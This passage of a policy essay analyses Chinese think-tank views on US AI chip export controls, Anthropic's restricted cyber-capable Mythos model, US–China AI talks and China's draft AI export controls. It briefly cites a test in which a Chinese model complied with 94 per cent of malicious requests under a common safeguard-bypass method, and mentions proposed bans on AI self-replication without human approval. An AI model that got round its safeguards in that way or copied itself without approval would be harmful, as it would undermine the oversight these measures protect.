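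Trade policy and chip policy have moved separately. Britain and Canada can welcome Chinese business without affecting the supply of lithography machines, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan loosened its equipment rules in 2025. Washington has also been forming new groups, including Pax Silica on semiconductors and FORGE on critical minerals. *Trump’s treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi*, a discussion of the Chatham House article by the Mexican university UDLAP, cites both as signs that Washington sees the limits of acting alone. Even Li does not claim that allies have broken with Washington over chips. The 2026 essay describes Japan as hostile and expects "continued restrictions on key technologies" from the West.

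### The technology institute's forecast

A separate CICIR analysis dealt directly with the chip rules. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had divided destinations into 19 that were low-risk, 25 that were embargoed, including China, and a middle tier of all others, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, so the rule did not treat all EU members alike. The Biden administration had wanted control over the technology, sales for American companies and bargaining power with other governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

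The repeal got a mixed reception among supporters of controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, accepted in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule was too rigid towards allies, but objected that the administration had no clear alternative for keeping chips from reaching China through other countries.

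Within days, a research team at the technology institute of CICIR (2025) published its own interpretation on CICIR's WeChat account. The Sinocism newsletter issue *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* (Bishop, 2025) gives the article's Chinese title as 美国对华AI遏压进入"特朗普2.0时代" and links to an English translation. The byline credits the team and no individual, so the article is not evidence of the personal views of the institute's Li Yan.

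In the team's view, American strategy had two halves. The first was 开源, or opening up a source, which meant spreading American technology around the world. The second was 截流, or cutting off a flow, which meant stopping the spread of Chinese AI. The team thought the aim was a global AI ecosystem without China. Sinocism translates the phrases as "open source" and "diversion", which could mislead English readers because the team was not writing about open-source software.

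The CICIR team thought that Trump officials and companies such as Nvidia disliked the rule because it burdened American business, damaged cooperation with allies and might push some countries towards China. It therefore did not see the repeal as a concession. It paid more attention to guidance issued the same day, in which BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. From this, the team forecast that controls on China under Trump would "only tighten, never loosen" (只增不减).

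Beijing was angry about the Ascend guidance too. Bishop reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it an attempt at "a complete blockade on China's chips". The commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A company outside China that was considering buying Ascend chips therefore faced legal risk from both governments. BIS soon removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its announcement.

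The forecast proved wrong within two months. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia it could sell the H20 to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In November Washington suspended its Entity List ownership rule as part of the truce. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 replacing the presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so looser American rules did not lead to a large influx of chips.

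The team was more accurate about strategy. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a similar "dual-track approach", in which Washington reviews chip exports more closely while helping American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Another commentary from Fudan University argues that Trump's repeals were "in no sense" a relaxation, and that the contest had moved from China's access to particular technologies to control of the global AI ecosystem. The team did not foresee that Washington might treat China itself as a market for spreading American technology. Lutnick's explanation and the H200 sales are hard to reconcile with a theory that Washington sought only to shut China out.

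The regulation the team had expected came eighteen months later, on 15 November 2026, when BIS (2026) released its rule on remote access to chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre in Malaysia rents a large number of Nvidia processors to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, the rule covers those processors, although neither the chips nor the customer is in China.

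The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company. All five countries were in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the administration has brought back a narrower version of a policy it had repealed as too burdensome. In Thailand, a US treaty ally, an American cloud company can qualify to receive the chips without a licence, while a Thai one has to apply.

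## What the essays conclude for China's strategy and for governing AI

Li's clearest advice to China comes in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), an essay dated 4 June 2026 about Claude Mythos, a language model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The American company Anthropic disclosed the model in April 2026 but gave access only to chosen organisations because it feared misuse. The essay treats this as a turning point and borrows the phrase "Mythos Moment" from The Economist.

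### Li's reading of the Mythos release

Anthropic shared the model with the American and British governments and with partners such as Amazon, Apple and Google. Li called this "an exclusive AI club" that shut most countries out of the most advanced technology, and thought it was meant to preserve American leadership. Li argued that a model that can break into banks, power grids and defence systems gives its owners great power over everyone else, so China needed "independent and controllable" technology more urgently than ever. If other countries cut China off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards, its national security would face "grave threats".

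Li also blamed Washington for letting a few companies decide how AI develops and who may use it. This complaint goes back to January 2025, when Li noted in *Navigating the Dynamics of Trump's Second Term* (Li, 2025) that Elon Musk had given $259 million to pro-Trump campaigns. Li observed that effective accelerationists and Trump's conservative supporters both wanted deregulation. Li expected deregulation to widen inequality and doubted that it would speed up American technology.

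By June 2026 Li saw an opportunity for China to regulate AI while developing it, and to offer the result to the world as a model. Li thought China could do this because the state can mobilise resources for large projects and has many places to apply AI. Li cited no Chinese laws in support, though companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding rules on content and security since August 2023.

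The evidence on dangerous capabilities is less favourable to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites tests by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and chose the figures, but Li offered no figures to support the opposite view.

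The essay ends with international rules. Li accused the West of dividing the world into closed technological blocs and described China as "a defender of global AI security" that opposes "technological blockades". Li recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of principles such as "AI for good", but named no institution that would write or enforce the rules.

This is close to the official line. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation, meant to keep the technology from becoming "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", the German broadcaster DW reported. A year later Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, according to Fortune (2026).

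*A Complex International Landscape Unfolds* (Li, 2025), an essay on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives stronger evidence that the West resists common rules. Li pointed out that 61 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the European Union, had signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain had not. Li saw this as a difference of principle over regulation and cooperation. That is only partly right for Britain, whose government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

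### Misuse or monopoly

Anthropic gave a different reason for restricting Mythos. According to its *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws, so Anthropic first gave Mythos to organisations that could repair important software, starting with 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 others in more than 15 countries.

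Giving defenders a head start explains why Anthropic restricted access, but not why it chose these partners. All 11 original partners are based in the United States. Chinese users benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, but software written in China for Chinese banks or power companies is unlikely to get the same help. Li's worry about security is therefore reasonable even if Anthropic was sincere about wanting to help defenders.

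Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead. In a paper published three weeks before Li's essay, it argued that America and its allies should try to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. It warned that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compared the paper's confidence to religious dogma.

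Even so, Anthropic's wish to lead does not show that it restricted Mythos for that reason. The restriction also kept out most American customers, who would have paid for the model. On 9 June, five days after Li's essay, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. Fable 5 is a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Its quick release fits a restriction meant to prevent misuse better than it fits the "closed monopolization" Li describes.

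On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Fortune (2026) listed the reported reasons as a warning from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, fears about cybersecurity, and concern that people in China had gained unauthorised access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

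The order supports Li's case for self-reliance far better than the original release did. Washington showed that it could cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, from a commercial AI model in a single evening. But the order also undermines Li's account of American policy as "laissez-faire", because the government overruled a company that publicly objected.

The ban was short. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos 5 went back to a set of American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, the two latest versions are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to "all users", while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research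 must apply for Mythos. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through a government cloud service (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

"All users" is unlikely to include people in China. Anthropic did not sell its models there even before Mythos, and since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. For most countries, Li's exclusive club has become a vetting procedure for the riskiest abilities, but it remains closed to China.

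### From interdependence to self-reliance

In 2019 Li told American readers that no country could make technological progress by relying on its own power, but in 2026 Li told them that China had to be able to rely on its own. These positions are compatible if Li prefers cooperation and treats self-reliance as the fallback. A manufacturer that buys a cheap part abroad may still pay to keep a second supplier in case the first stops selling. "Independent and controllable" technology can be this kind of insurance, without requiring China to make everything itself. The wording of the 2026 essay fits this reading, since it describes the danger as what would happen "should China face" a blockade.

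But Beijing was pursuing self-reliance well before the measures that Li objects to. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and a year later launched Made in China 2025, a plan to build up advanced industries at home. *Seizing Core Technologies* (Segal 2019), published about three months after Li's first essay, found that China was responding to American pressure by working harder to develop "core technologies" at home, while its diplomats stressed the shared benefits of Chinese innovation. This suggests that Chinese policy already had both parts, and that Li's 2019 and 2026 essays differ mainly in which one they emphasise.

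The 2019 argument also gives reason to question whether the fallback of self-reliance can work. If no country can advance alone, China can't either, and self-reliance will be slow and expensive. The Chinese companies that Han and colleagues found "reinventing the wheel" are evidence of this, as is the shortage of Chinese chips. An analysis cited by Anthropic predicted that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Li could reply that a weak domestic chip is better than a foreign one China can't get. But the 2026 essay doesn't discuss what self-reliance would cost, how long it would take or which technologies should come first.

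In February 2025 Li also criticised other countries for pursuing "sovereign AI", or national control over AI, warning that it would weaken international cooperation and fragment the world's technology. Li discussed it alongside Trump's $500 billion Stargate project and French plans for 109 billion euros of private investment. China's pursuit of its own models, chips and standards is sovereign AI too. Li might argue that China was forced into it, but France could make the same argument because it depends on American companies.

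### The technology institute's proposals

In the same month as the Mythos essay, CGAIG's journal published the article by Li Yan of the technology institute on how states could govern AI together. It is longer and more cautious than Li's essay, and it is about the United States and China only in places.

Li Yan of the technology institute starts from the premise that existing AI rules fall short of what the world needs. There are more than 50 AI governance initiatives, but most are voluntary. Developers improve their models within months or weeks, while governments take years to negotiate. Part of the problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is common to all new technology. The harms are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are obvious, people depend on the technology and changing course is expensive.

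Rivalry makes the gap harder to close. According to the account in CGAIG's journal, governments that think AI will decide who is most powerful compete over chips, talent, data and standards, and become suspicious of each other's proposed rules. They then hesitate to share data, discuss military uses or assess risks jointly, and put less effort into measures that would benefit everyone. This lack of cooperation gives them less reason to trust each other in the future.

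The article describes four "paradoxes", or conflicts between worthwhile goals. Security controls can slow innovation, countries' different interests make coordination difficult, and shared ethical principles mean different things in different cultures. The fourth conflict, between national security and the global public interest, is the most relevant to US-China rivalry. Li Yan of the technology institute accepts that governments have good reason to put security first. But defining security too broadly splits supply chains and standards into rival camps, which damages everyone's security. Dangerous technology spreads to anyone who wants it if governments give up security limits altogether.

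Anthropic is again the example. In 2026 the US Department of War put the company on a restricted list because, according to CGAIG's journal, it refused to supply its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. This example shows Anthropic in conflict with its own government, whereas Li's essay describes it as controlling access to a Western club.

The proposed remedy is to let "small cooperation" drive "large mechanisms". Governments would address easy problems before hard ones, do technical work before setting rules, and run pilot projects before wide use. Two countries might begin by agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, then compare results, and later turn the method into a standard others can adopt. Other suggested topics include detecting deepfakes, responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks and keeping humans in charge of autonomous weapons. Companies and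 research institutes could do some of this work when relations between governments are poor.

Li Yan of the technology institute also proposes a "core governance circle" of countries that already agree on many issues. These countries would share information, align standards and test models together, and others would join once they saw results. Li doesn't specify in the article whether the United States and China would both belong. If either stayed out, the circle would look much like the exclusive groups that Li condemns, except that it is meant to grow.

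The most demanding proposal sets safety limits for AI models. Models that could credibly cause mass casualties, paralyse critical infrastructure or lead to similar disasters would cross a "red line", and their developers would have to suspend work on them at once and submit to third-party checks. Models with unusual or worrying abilities would cross a "yellow line" and face closer monitoring and "restricted application scenarios". A separate list of prohibitions includes letting AI carry out large destructive cyberattacks autonomously or copy itself without human approval. The article leaves open who would do the checks, which is a serious omission when the main problem is distrust.

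The article does not mention Mythos, but by its standard Mythos would surely cross at least the yellow line, because it can find and exploit flaws in critical software. Restricting its use would then be the correct response, though Li attributed this kind of step to a desire for monopoly.

Both authors want multilateral rules, endorse China's 2023 initiative, oppose rival blocs and think the United States has regulated too loosely. Li gives more weight to competition and hopes that China's model will help it "seize the initiative in institutional competition". Li Yan of the technology institute treats competition mainly as an obstacle and gives more thought to how countries that distrust each other could begin cooperating. Neither examines how China's conduct might have contributed to the distrust.

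### Talks while controls tighten

The two Chinese authors and Anthropic differ on whether rivals can cooperate on AI while restricting each other's access to it. Li expected bloc rivalry to make global governance more disorderly. Li Yan of the technology institute thought modest cooperation was possible despite the rivalry. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if the United States already has a large lead.

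Chinese specialists expected cooperation to be hardest on sensitive subjects. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, saw "significant practical constraints" on cooperation over AI and nuclear weapons because neither country wants to reveal its capabilities. It recommended cooperating in less sensitive areas, and on military questions it preferred building on principles both governments had already accepted. In November 2024, about two weeks before Washington tightened its chip controls, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

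The second Trump administration has followed a similar course. Trump visited China in May 2026, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the meeting as a step towards more pragmatic talks on AI. When Xi came to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

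They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would cover both the risks and the benefits of the technology. But *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs", and Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements.

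Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

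In the same month, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The two governments still talked despite the tighter controls. Anthropic had wanted the United States to have a large lead before such talks, but the best Chinese models were only months behind. This is an imperfect test, because Washington had also loosened some chip sales to China that year and the trade truce gave both governments a reason to be polite.

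So far the talks have produced few commitments that either government could hold the other to. An incident channel is the kind of small, practical step that Li Yan of the technology institute recommends. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers, for example, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before Washington took it for an attack. But the channel works only if someone answers, and China might not, since it suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Joint testing of models would be better evidence that small steps lead to larger cooperation, because each country would have to show the other something it would prefer to keep secret.

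### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, between the two summits, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A bank in Brazil could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a licence to install it in the bank's own data centre. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and licensing would be simpler for other open-source exports.

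These controls are hard to reconcile with Li's statement that China opposes "technological blockades", though "blockade" arguably means something narrower than export restrictions. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the exemption for published work protects the open models that many foreign developers use. The American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to hold back a whole sector of one country's economy.

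However, the ministry also said one aim was to prevent misuse. Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Mythos, but Li treated the restriction as an attempt to keep a technological lead. The same standard should apply to both explanations, whether in accepting them or in looking for a strategic motive.

Li wrote before the draft appeared and may yet address it. China had introduced similar controls before. In August 2020 Beijing added content recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok, and the rare earth rules followed in 2025. Such controls give China some of the "offensive" capability that Wang, Li's CICIR colleague, called for in 2021. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the new controls already require exporters to register the listed technologies in advance until the final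 list takes effect.
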